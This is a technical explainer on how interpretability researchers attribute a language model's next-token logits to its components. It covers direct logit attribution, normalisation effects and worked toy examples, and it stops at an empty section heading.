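# Attributing Next-Token Predictions to Components at the Final Layer of Language Models

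## What happens between the last layer and the predicted token?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Interpretability is the study of how such networks compute their outputs, and some of its methods start at the end of this computation. They divide the model's score for one candidate token among the parts of the network that produced it, or measure a closely related quantity. This is feasible because the last step of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is simple. The model takes a vector that is the sum of pieces supplied by earlier parts of the network and compares it with a fixed list of other vectors, one for each possible token.

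Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector of 7,168 numbers, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of 61 blocks, each containing an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It then converts the resulting vector at the last position of the prompt into probabilities for the next token. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, appends it and repeats the process, so a one-paragraph answer takes a hundred or more separate predictions. Attribution at the final layer deals with one prediction at a time.

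### The residual stream

A layer in a transformer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made it the basis of their analysis of small transformers. Researchers speak of layers "reading from" the stream and "writing to" it. After the last of $L$ blocks, the stream at the last position holds

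$$r = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right),$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the last token and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the vectors that the attention layer and the MLP of block $l$ wrote at that position. The vector $r$ is the final state.

The sum can be split further within each attention layer, which consists of several heads that run in parallel. The layer is usually described as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the matrix into one slice per head gives exactly the same output as a sum of separate head outputs. Each head moves information by taking a weighted average over the current and earlier positions and writing the result at the current one. In the prompt "The capital of France is", attention is the only way information about "France" can reach the position of "is", where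 the model predicts the next token.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Each number the function produces is the activation of one neuron. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the MLP's output as a sum over neurons, each contributing its activation times a fixed vector. DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaces the single MLP of older models with many small ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for any given token. The outputs of those experts are also added together.

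A component is any part of the model that adds a vector to the residual stream: the embedding, a head, an MLP or a single neuron. Analysts can choose how finely to divide the model, as long as they don't count both an MLP and its neurons. The embedding is included because it also has a direct path to the output. Elhage and colleagues found that this path mostly carries statistics about which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

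Some of the newest models do not use the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4 has four parallel residual streams, with learned weights for reading from and writing to them and a small matrix at each layer that mixes them. By the end, an early layer's contribution has therefore been multiplied by all the later mixing matrices. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Switching off the mixing in the last 21 of its 43 layers raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%, while switching it off in the first 22 raised it by 41%. Simple addition within each stream is therefore a fair description of this model's later layers, but not its early ones.

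In a standard transformer, every layer output enters the sum with a weight of one. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) replaces these fixed weights with learned ones that vary with the input, both for the layers and for the final output. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a 93-layer model, uses this scheme with its layers grouped into eight blocks. In both designs, the final state is still a weighted sum of component outputs, so one can attribute a prediction to components after recording the weights from a particular run. But the weights themselves depend on the component outputs, and an attribution that treats the weights as constants leaves out that influence.

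### From the final state to a probability

Before the model compares the final state with anything, it rescales it. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm for this:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(r_j-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many later models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the bias:

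$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} r_j^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Most of these steps don't complicate attribution. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are fixed linear operations, so one can merge them into the matrix that follows. The exception is the division by $\sigma$, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole final state, every component slightly affects how much all the others count.

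The next step is the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro that makes more than 900 million numbers. The model takes the dot product of each row with the normalised final state, and the result is the token's logit, an unnormalised score (some models add a constant for each token). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

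$$z_t = u_t \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(r), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}.$$

A toy model with one block and two-dimensional vectors shows the whole path. Suppose that for "The capital of France is" the embedding of the last token is $(1,0)$, one attention head writes $(0,3)$ and the MLP writes $(2,1)$. These add up to a final state of $(3,4)$. RMSNorm, with $\gamma$ set to one and $\epsilon$ ignored, divides this by $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$ to give about $(0.85, 1.13)$. If the vocabulary holds only "Paris", "Rome" and "London", with unembedding rows $(1,2)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, the logits are 3.11, 1.70 and 0.28, and softmax gives probabilities of 76.8%, 18.7% and 4.5%.

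Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter for the prediction. After the softmax, the program that runs the model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If it draws "Rome", attribution can explain why that token had a probability of 18.7%, but not why the draw produced it.

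### Three meanings of "final layer"

"Final layer" can mean the last transformer block (the last attention layer and MLP), the final state (the vector after every component has added its output), or the readout (the normalisation and unembedding that turn the final state into logits).

Final-layer attribution explains the readout of the final state. Showing that the last block determined the prediction would require separate evidence. For example, the model in McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), *The Hydra Effect*, is a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks. Counting whole layers, its final state is a sum of 65 vectors: 32 from attention layers, 32 from MLPs, and the embedding. Only two of them come from the last block. The vector from block 18's attention layer is added to the sum in the same way as the vector from the last MLP, and if it extends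 further in the direction of the right token, it contributes more to that token's score.

Attributing a prediction to components also differs from attributing it to the words of the prompt, and Ferrando and colleagues treat the two as separate families of methods. In the toy model, knowing that the attention head contributed heavily to "Paris" doesn't tell us whether the head drew on "France", "capital" or both. Finding out requires tracing the head's inputs back to earlier positions, and those inputs are themselves produced by earlier layers.

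### Effects, ablation and faithfulness

Ablation is one way to measure how much a component matters. It replaces the component's output while the model runs with zeros, its average over other inputs, or its value on another prompt. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes causal interventions of this kind as the gold standard for locating a behaviour in a model, but also as computationally demanding. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, in which case the experiment measures the response to a strange input as well as the loss of the component. Values from other prompts avoid some of this problem but are noisy, and McGrath and colleagues took replacement values from 15 alternative prompts.

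The measured effect of an ablation depends on how much of the network we recompute afterwards. The direct effect of a component is the change in the output when we subtract its vector from the final state and recompute only the readout. In the toy model, subtracting the head's $(0,3)$ leaves $(3,1)$, and the logit of "Paris" falls from 3.11 to 2.24, a direct effect of 0.88. (McGrath and colleagues also keep the normalisation divisor fixed, which makes the arithmetic linear but changes the number.) The total effect is the change in the output when we alter the component and run all later layers again on the altered stream. Suppose that without the head's output, the toy MLP writes $(2,2)$ instead of $(2,1)$. The final state is then $(3,2)$, the logit of "Paris" is 2.75, and the total effect of the head is only 0.37.

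A component's direct effect can be larger or smaller than its total effect, and the gap varies with depth. McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts that called for a factual completion and found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because their output mattered chiefly as input to later layers. Only components at the predicting position can have a direct effect, since anything written at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head first.

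The direct and total effects of the last MLP are the same, as long as both are calculated with the same replacement value and the same treatment of the normalisation, because only the readout comes after it. In a standard transformer, it is the only layer whose total effect can be measured from the final state alone. The heads of the last attention layer can also affect the prediction through the last MLP, which takes their output as part of its input. Pythia-160M, a small model tested in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), is an exception because the attention layer and the MLP of each block run in parallel on the same input. In that model, only the final normalisation can respond to the loss of a head in the last attention layer.

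These definitions give faithfulness a workable meaning. Informally, a faithful explanation is one that reflects the model's actual reasoning, which is hard to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which attribution scores are faithful, relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance, if they predict what those interventions do to the output. It also requires that the model has met such altered states in training. This seems too demanding for ordinary models, which are not trained with heads missing, but the first condition is useful without it. Under that condition, whether a method is faithful depends on the interventions and tolerance chosen. In the toy model, a score of 0.88 for the head would predict its direct effect perfectly but overstate its total effect by more than a factor of two.

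### What the methods measure

Three families of methods work with the readout. Direct logit attribution measures how much each component contributed to a token's score by projecting the component's output on the token's unembedding row. The logit lens and its successors apply the readout to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there, and so might show "Paris" taking the lead at block 20 of 32. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two by what they examine, which is the accumulated stream for the lens and the output of a single layer or head for direct logit attribution. Gradient-based methods measure how fast the output would rise or fall if a given vector changed slightly. An analyst can get a score for every component from one run of the model, plus one backward pass if gradients are involved, whereas ablation needs a new run for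 each component. This saving in computation is a large part of the methods' appeal, since a model can have thousands of heads and far more neurons.

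## How is a logit divided among the components that produced it?

A token's logit is the dot product of a fixed vector with the normalised final state, and the final state is the sum of the components' outputs. The dot product of a vector with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so the logit splits into one number for each component. Direct logit attribution (DLA) computes these numbers. The only complication is that the model normalises the sum before taking the dot product.

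### The derivation

Let $c_1,\dots,c_n$ be the vectors that the components added to the residual stream at the predicting position, so that the final state is $r=\sum_i c_i$. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token $t$ is

$$z_t = u_t\cdot\left(\gamma\odot\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)=\frac{(\gamma\odot u_t)\cdot r}{\sigma}.$$

The second form merges the gain $\gamma$ into the unembedding row. With $w_t=\gamma\odot u_t$ for the merged row and the sum in place of $r$, this becomes

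$$z_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_t\cdot c_i}{\sigma},\qquad \mathrm{DLA}_{i,t}=\frac{w_t\cdot c_i}{\sigma}.$$

To compute the scores, an analyst runs the model once on the prompt, records every component's output and the divisor $\sigma$, and takes the dot products. Every score uses the same recorded $\sigma$, called the frozen scale, and the scores add up exactly to the logit. Freezing the scale introduces an error only when someone uses a score to predict the effect of removing a component, because removing it would also change $\sigma$.

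LayerNorm brings in a few more terms. Because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, we can centre the final state by subtracting from each component the mean of its own entries, $\bar c_i$. With the bias $\beta$, the constant $b_t$ that some models add to each logit, and $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones, the full sum is

$$z_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_t\cdot(c_i-\bar c_i\mathbf{1})}{\sigma}+u_t\cdot\beta+b_t.$$

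The last two terms don't depend on the prompt or belong to any component. They raise the logits of some tokens relative to others, and an analyst has to list them separately or the scores will not add up to the logit.

Attention layers and MLPs can have their own biases, and how to count them is a matter of convention. The code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), from the interpretability library TransformerLens, shows one convention. An attention layer's bias is not the output of any particular head, so the library puts it in a separate item labelled "bias". The library adds an MLP's bias to that item only if the analyst splits the MLP into neurons. Otherwise, the bias stays in the MLP's output. Older models also add a vector for each token's position in the text, which counts as a component alongside the embedding.

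### A worked example

A second toy model shows the arithmetic. For "The capital of France is", the embedding of the last token is $(1,0)$, the only attention head writes $(3,1)$ and the MLP writes $(0,3)$. The final state is $(4,4)$, and its root mean square is 4. The model has no gain or bias. Its vocabulary is "Paris", "London" and "the", with unembedding rows $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Each score in the table is the dot product of the component's vector with the token's row, divided by 4.

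| Component | Vector | Paris | London | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Head | (3, 1) | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| MLP | (0, 3) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sum (the logit) | (4, 4) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The head contributes more than half of the logit of "Paris". The MLP contributes a quarter, but it adds the same 0.75 to the logits of the other two tokens, so it does not change the probabilities. This is one reason analysts often attribute the difference between two logits instead of a single logit.

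The scores add up to the logit because every component is divided by the same number. If we normalised each vector by its own root mean square, the three scores for "Paris" would be 2.83, 3.13 and 1.41, which add up to about 7.4 instead of 3. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) gives a formula that applies LayerNorm to each component's output. Taken literally, it would normalise each component separately in this way, though the paper notes that LayerNorm can be reduced to a scaling factor for its purposes. Ferrando and colleagues leave the divisor out of their formula, which gives 2, 7 and 3 for "Paris" in the toy model. These scores have the right proportions but are not in units of logits, and comparing them across prompts is risky because $\sigma$ differs between prompts.

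### Where the method came from

Direct logit attribution (DLA) grew out of the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. Chughtai and colleagues describe DLA as an extension of the lens that examines each separate addition to the running total instead of the total itself.

In practice, DLA and the lens use different divisors. TransformerLens keeps the recorded scale for DLA but recomputes it at each depth for the lens. If the divisors were the same, each lens reading would be a running total of DLA scores. In the toy model, the reading for "Paris" would then be 2.25 after the embedding and the head, and would rise to 3 after the MLP. With the recomputed scale, the state before the MLP, $(4,1)$, is divided by its own root mean square of 2.92, which gives a reading of 3.09. The reading then falls to 3 after the MLP, even though the MLP has a positive DLA score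 for "Paris".

The algebra comes from the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues. They studied small attention-only models, set normalisation and biases aside, and expanded the product of the layers into a sum of paths, each running from an input token to the logits. A model with one attention layer has a direct path from the embedding and one path through each head. If we also fix the attention weights at their recorded values, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. A second layer adds paths in which one head takes an earlier head's output as input.

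DLA is coarser than this expansion because it combines all the paths that end in the same component. For example, a second-layer head's score combines what it copied from an embedding with what it copied from a first-layer head. But DLA is much easier to use, because it gives one number per component for a chosen token on a chosen prompt. Elhage and colleagues' table for a single head has an entry for every pair of source and output tokens, or about 2.5 billion entries with a vocabulary of 50,000.

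In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used logit attribution to study how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". They scored each attention head by its contribution to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The method has since become routine. The TransformerLens documentation calls looking for the components most responsible for a behaviour "a very common first step", and the library can do this in a couple of lines of code.

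### Splitting a head by source token and an MLP by neuron

The same linearity lets us divide heads and MLPs further. A head's output is a weighted average over positions. If $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ is the value vector from that position after the head's output matrix has projected it back to the width of the stream, then

$$c_{\text{head}}=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j,\qquad \mathrm{DLA}_{\text{head},j,t}=\frac{\alpha_j\,(w_t\cdot v_j)}{\sigma}.$$

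Suppose the toy head puts half of its attention on "France", where the projected value vector is $(5,1)$, and a quarter on "capital", where it is $(2,2)$. The other positions share the last quarter and have value vectors of zero. Multiplying each vector by its attention weight gives $(2.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$, which add up to the head's output of $(3,1)$. The position of "France" contributes 1.375 of the head's 1.75 for "Paris", and the position of "capital" contributes 0.375.

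The attention weights alone would understate the share contributed by "France". The weights are two to one in favour of "France", but the contributions are almost four to one, because the value vector at "France" points further in the direction of "Paris".

An MLP's score splits by neuron in the same way. Neuron $k$ has an activation $n_k$ and a fixed output vector $o_k$, and its score is $n_k(w_t\cdot o_k)/\sigma$. Suppose the toy MLP has two neurons, one with activation 2 and output vector $(1,1)$, the other with activation 1 and output vector $(-2,1)$. They write $(2,2)$ and $(-2,1)$. Their scores are 1.5 and −0.75 for "Paris", 1 and −0.25 for "London", and 0.5 and 0.25 for "the". The first neuron raises "Paris" the most and the second lowers it the most, but these differences between tokens cancel, so the MLP gives all three tokens the same total score.

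Storing a full vector for every neuron takes so much memory that, according to TransformerLens, it works only for small models or short inputs. We can avoid storing these vectors by reordering the operations. We first take the dot product of each neuron's fixed output vector with $w_t$, which leaves one number per neuron, and then multiply by the activation and divide by the scale.

Ferrando and colleagues trace the neuron split to a 2022 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, and the source-token split to a 2023 paper by Ferrando and co-authors. Chughtai and colleagues, also in 2023, presented a source-token split as their own contribution. Both source-token splits build on the description of an attention head in Elhage and colleagues' framework.

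### Factual recall as a sum

Chughtai and colleagues studied how a model completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations including sports, capitals and countries, and kept only those for which the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits. They worked mostly on Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters.

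For each head, they divided the DLA on the right answer between the subject tokens ("The Colosseum") and the relation tokens ("is in the country of"). They called the head a subject head if the subject's share was more than ten times the relation's, averaged over the prompts for one relation. They called it a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They admit that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

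The subject heads retrieve facts about the subject whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still adds substantially to the logit for "basketball". The relation heads raise the logits of many answers of the right type, such as countries, and their outputs hardly depend on the subject. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between athletes on sports prompts, performance did not fall on average. Like the relation heads, the MLPs at the last position raise the logits of many answers of the right type without raising the correct one more than the others.

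Mixed heads show best why the source-token split is useful. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 of layer 22 adds 1.427 to the logit for "basketball", of which 0.397 comes from the subject's tokens and 1.026 from the relation's. The relation's tokens alone would put "games" ahead, with 1.082. The subject's tokens favour "basketball" by enough to put it first in the head's total, with 1.427 against 1.354 for "games". Without the split, we would see that the head favours "basketball" but not that it combines evidence from the subject and the relation.

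Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern additive. Several components independently raise the logit of the right answer, and each also raises a different set of other tokens. The right answer ends up with the highest logit because the components' outputs overlap on it. They compare this to a test for divisibility by six that gives one point for divisibility by two and one for divisibility by three, then subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of six, though neither point is enough to identify one by itself.

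Across the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, with the logit measured relative to the average over the vocabulary. These figures leave out several components that lowered the answer's logit, so they describe only how the support for the answer is divided.

The researchers also tested the four mechanisms by cutting each one's direct path to the logits. Each cut raised the model's loss in all eight relations they report, by 11% to 714%. This is good evidence that all four matter at the readout. The researchers cut only the direct paths because later layers tend to compensate for a lost mechanism in this kind of task, so the test doesn't measure the effect of losing a mechanism when later layers can respond.

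Splitting a head's contribution by source token identifies the positions the head reads from, but the information at a position may come from other tokens. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, one head draws almost entirely on the relation's tokens, yet picks out basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation's positions back to the subject's, the head instead raised the logits of the same set of sports for every athlete. Earlier layers had evidently copied information about the athlete to the position of "sport", where the head read it.

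### A full account of in-context learning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) makes thorough use of DLA. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The study's prompts are lists of short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label. For example, a complaint about cold soup might be labeled "bar" and a happy evening "foo". The last label is missing, and the model has to supply it.

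Gao and Gao divide up the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. For labels of one token, this equals the logit difference. The decomposition is therefore the one derived above with a different row:

$$z_y-z_{y'}=\sum_i\frac{w\cdot c_i}{\sigma},\qquad w=\gamma\odot(u_y-u_{y'}).$$

Gao and Gao recorded the output of every head and MLP, added up the scores, and compared the total with the model's margin on each prompt. The mean error was 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. A nat is the natural unit of log-probability, and a margin of one nat makes a label about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. Since the formula is an identity, the error presumably comes from running the models in low-precision arithmetic. They treat the agreement as a check on their bookkeeping and state that it is not a test of faithfulness.

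The table gives their results for Qwen on prompts with twelve labelled examples. The last column shows what changed when they replaced the unlabelled sentence with one of the opposite class, which made the other label correct.

| Part of Qwen3-4B | Contribution to the margin (nats) | Change after the swap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
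| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

Attention in the last six layers makes nearly all of the direct contribution to the logit. Gao and Gao describe the final MLPs as a prior toward the label the model has seen most often. After the swap, the MLPs' contribution moves in the opposite direction to the answer, offsetting part of the change.

The direct swing is concentrated in a small share of the heads, but no single head dominates. In Qwen, 14 of the 1,152 heads account for half of the swing and 46 account for 80%. In SmolLM3, 8 of the 576 heads account for half and 45 for 80%. The DLA formula helps explain the spread, because it limits a head's score to the product of its attention to the labels, the size of the difference it writes between them and the length of $w$, divided by $\sigma$. No head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so a margin of 1.3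 nats would need at least seven heads.

From this, Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last layers would reduce the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The margin fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.56 to a gain of 0.24. They count this as weak support, which seems generous given that the interval includes zero.

### Credit goes to the last writer

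DLA, in Gao and Gao's words, "credits each nat to the last component that wrote it", and not to its source. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, makes the reason visible in one line. Leaving normalisation aside, if a head writes the vector $a$ and $R(a)$ is everything that the later layers compute after it, then

$$\text{logits}=W_U\,a+W_U\,R(a).$$

The first term is the head's DLA. The second includes any influence the head has through later layers, which DLA attributes entirely to those layers. We can't attribute the whole second term to the head either, because the later layers would have written something even without the head. Separating the head's influence from what those layers would have written anyway requires an intervention.

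Gao and Gao carried out such interventions, and the results differ sharply from the direct accounting. In the table, attention in layers 21–29 accounts for 0.36 of the 1.33-nat swing, or about a quarter. But when they inserted those layers' attention outputs from the swapped prompt into the original run and let the later layers respond, the margin moved by 1.10 nats, or 83% of the swing. Layers 21–29 contain the heads that look up the matching examples and collect their labels. Copying heads in layers 30–35 then read those labels and write much of the answer, so DLA gives these later heads most of the credit.

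A follow-up experiment traced the output of twenty of these lookup heads. Between a quarter and a third of the output's effect passed through late attention heads, about 40% passed through late MLPs, and the remaining third went straight to the logits. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, blocking the late attention heads and MLPs from responding did not reduce the effect, which suggests that its lookup heads write to the logits directly. DLA would therefore come much closer to finding the source of the answer in Llama than in Qwen.

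The gap is widest for two heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, which compute the class of the unlabelled sentence. Inserting their outputs from the swapped prompt moved the margin by 0.53 nats, or 40% of the full swing. When Gao and Gao repeated this with the later attention queries and MLPs held at their original values, the margin moved by only 0.01 nats. Ranking heads by DLA would therefore assign these two almost no credit for what they compute about the sentence.

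## How much does the final normalisation distort that division?

With a frozen scale, DLA scores add up exactly to the logit. But a component's score can differ from the amount the logit would fall if the component were removed, which is how people often read it. Even if the outputs of later layers stayed the same, removing the component would change the length of the final state, so the normalisation would divide everything else by a different number.

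### The direct effect and its approximation

Let $\sigma$ be the divisor for the full final state $r$, and $\sigma'$ the divisor for $r-c_i$, the final state without component $i$. In a model with RMSNorm, the two quantities are

$$\mathrm{DLA}_{i,t}=\frac{w_t\cdot c_i}{\sigma},\qquad \mathrm{DE}_{i,t}=\frac{w_t\cdot r}{\sigma}-\frac{w_t\cdot(r-c_i)}{\sigma'}.$$

DE is the direct effect. Baroni and colleagues, who compare the two in models with LayerNorm, treat DLA as an approximation to it. If $\sigma'$ were equal to $\sigma$, the formulas would give the same number. Otherwise, a little algebra gives the gap:

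$$\mathrm{DE}_{i,t}=\mathrm{DLA}_{i,t}-\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\left(z_t-\mathrm{DLA}_{i,t}\right).$$

The last bracket is what all the other components contribute to the logit. Removing a component takes away its contribution and also rescales the others'.

In the toy model with the final state $(4,4)$, removing the MLP's $(0,3)$ leaves $(4,1)$ and lowers the divisor from 4 to 2.92. The smaller divisor raises the other two components' combined contribution to the logit of "Paris" from 2.25 to 3.09, which more than makes up for the loss of the MLP's 0.75.

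| Component removed | Remaining state | New divisor | Logit of "Paris" | Direct effect | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 4) | 3.54 | 2.83 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Head | (1, 3) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.76 | 1.75 |
| MLP | (4, 1) | 2.92 | 3.09 | −0.09 | 0.75 |

DLA overstates the embedding's direct effect almost threefold and the head's more than twofold, and it gives the MLP the wrong sign. But the direct effects add up to only 0.85, while the logit is 3. An analyst therefore has to choose between DLA scores, which sum to the logit, and direct effects, which predict how removing a component changes it.

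Removing the MLP also raises the probability of "Paris" from 66.5% to 75.9%, because the smaller divisor widens the gaps between the remaining logits. Under a frozen scale, removing it would not change the probabilities, because the MLP adds the same 0.75 to all three tokens' logits.

Freezing the scale is nevertheless standard practice. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, uses a "fixed-scale approximation" to score the layers of small models trained on an in-context learning task. Some researchers extend it to the normalisations inside the model. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) treated every LayerNorm as linear in a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello, which let them trace contributions back through several layers.

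Freezing can also serve as an experimental control. An ablation in the middle of a model changes the divisors of all later normalisations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) held those divisors fixed in GPT-2 Small to separate this rescaling from real compensation by other heads.

### Length and direction

The MLP's change of sign has a geometric explanation. We can split each component's vector into a part that lies along the final state and a part at right angles to it:

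$$c_i=\alpha_i\,r+c_i^{\perp},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{c_i\cdot r}{r\cdot r}.$$

The shares $\alpha_i$ add up to one, and the perpendicular parts cancel out. The part along $r$ affects only the length of the final state, which the normalisation removes almost exactly (the constant $\epsilon$ causes a very slight error). If a component pointed exactly along the final state and supplied a third of its length, DLA would attribute a third of every logit to it, even though removing it would leave the logits essentially unchanged.

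In the toy model, the shares are 0.125 for the embedding, 0.5 for the head and 0.375 for the MLP. Multiplying each component's share by the logit of 3 gives the portion of that component's DLA score that comes from length alone.

| Component | From the part along the final state | From the perpendicular part | DLA for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Head | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
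| MLP | 1.125 | −0.375 | 0.75 |

The MLP's positive score comes entirely from its contribution to the length. In the direction that matters after normalisation, it pushes away from "Paris".

For a component that is small compared with the final state, the direct effect is approximately the perpendicular column, $\mathrm{DLA}_{i,t}-\alpha_i z_t$, so dividing the model more finely doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a head supplies 1% of the final state's length and 1% of a logit. Removing the head takes away its contribution but also shrinks the divisor by about 1%, and the two effects on the logit cancel almost exactly. DLA still gives the head a positive score, even though its direct effect is close to zero.

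The same geometry affects training. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves that, with the final normalisation, the gradient of the loss at the final state is perpendicular to that state, so a model cannot reduce its loss just by making the state longer. Without the normalisation, once the right token has the highest logit, a longer final state widens the gaps between logits and lowers the loss, so training tends to inflate the logits. The paper describes the final normalisation as an anchor for the scale of the output.

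### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

An example with three components in two dimensions can exaggerate the problem. Baroni and colleagues compared ordinary GPT-2 models with versions in which the divisor is a constant to see how much the divisor matters in a real language model.

To make these versions, they replaced the $\sigma$ in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, the average standard deviation at the time of the replacement, which left only linear operations. Replacing all of them at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they replaced one at a time while continuing to train on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They counted 37 LayerNorm operations in GPT-2 Small, treating the inputs to queries and keys separately from the inputs to values. They started with the MLPs at step 20, continued with the attention layers, and reached the final normalisation at step 104. Training continued to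 step 300, with about half a million tokens per step. They also added a penalty for differences between positions in the standard deviation of the final state.

The increase in loss was small. The table shows the loss on held-out OpenWebText, measured as the average negative log-probability of the correct token, in nats. The last column comes from Kanavalau and colleagues, who gradually blended all the normalisations into linear maps at the same time and penalised departures from a fixed target length.

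| Model | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Removed one at a time | Removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for a model of GPT-2's scale with a different attention function. Removing all 25 of its normalisations raised the loss by 0.009 nats, after fine-tuning on about 1.3 billion tokens.

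Baroni and colleagues then computed both DLA and the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They defined the error as the average absolute gap between the two, divided by the average absolute direct effect. The error in the toy model is 210%.

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error of DLA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
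| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 58% | 39–75% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, since a constant divisor makes the two formulas identical. The 49% is the informative figure, and it comes from the original model, so it doesn't depend on how well the altered models resemble GPT-2. Extra training alone does not explain the improvement, since the figure was higher after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the two intervals overlap too much to conclude that fine-tuning made DLA worse.

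An error of 49% is too large to ignore when estimating the effect of removing a head. However, this figure is an average dominated by heads with large gaps, and it covers attention heads but not MLPs. It also applies only to the logit of a single token. The correction in the gap formula is proportional to what the other components contribute to that logit, and part of their contribution may be an amount shared by all tokens, which does not affect the prediction. The shared amount cancels in a logit difference, so the error there could be quite different.

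### Attribution patching did not improve

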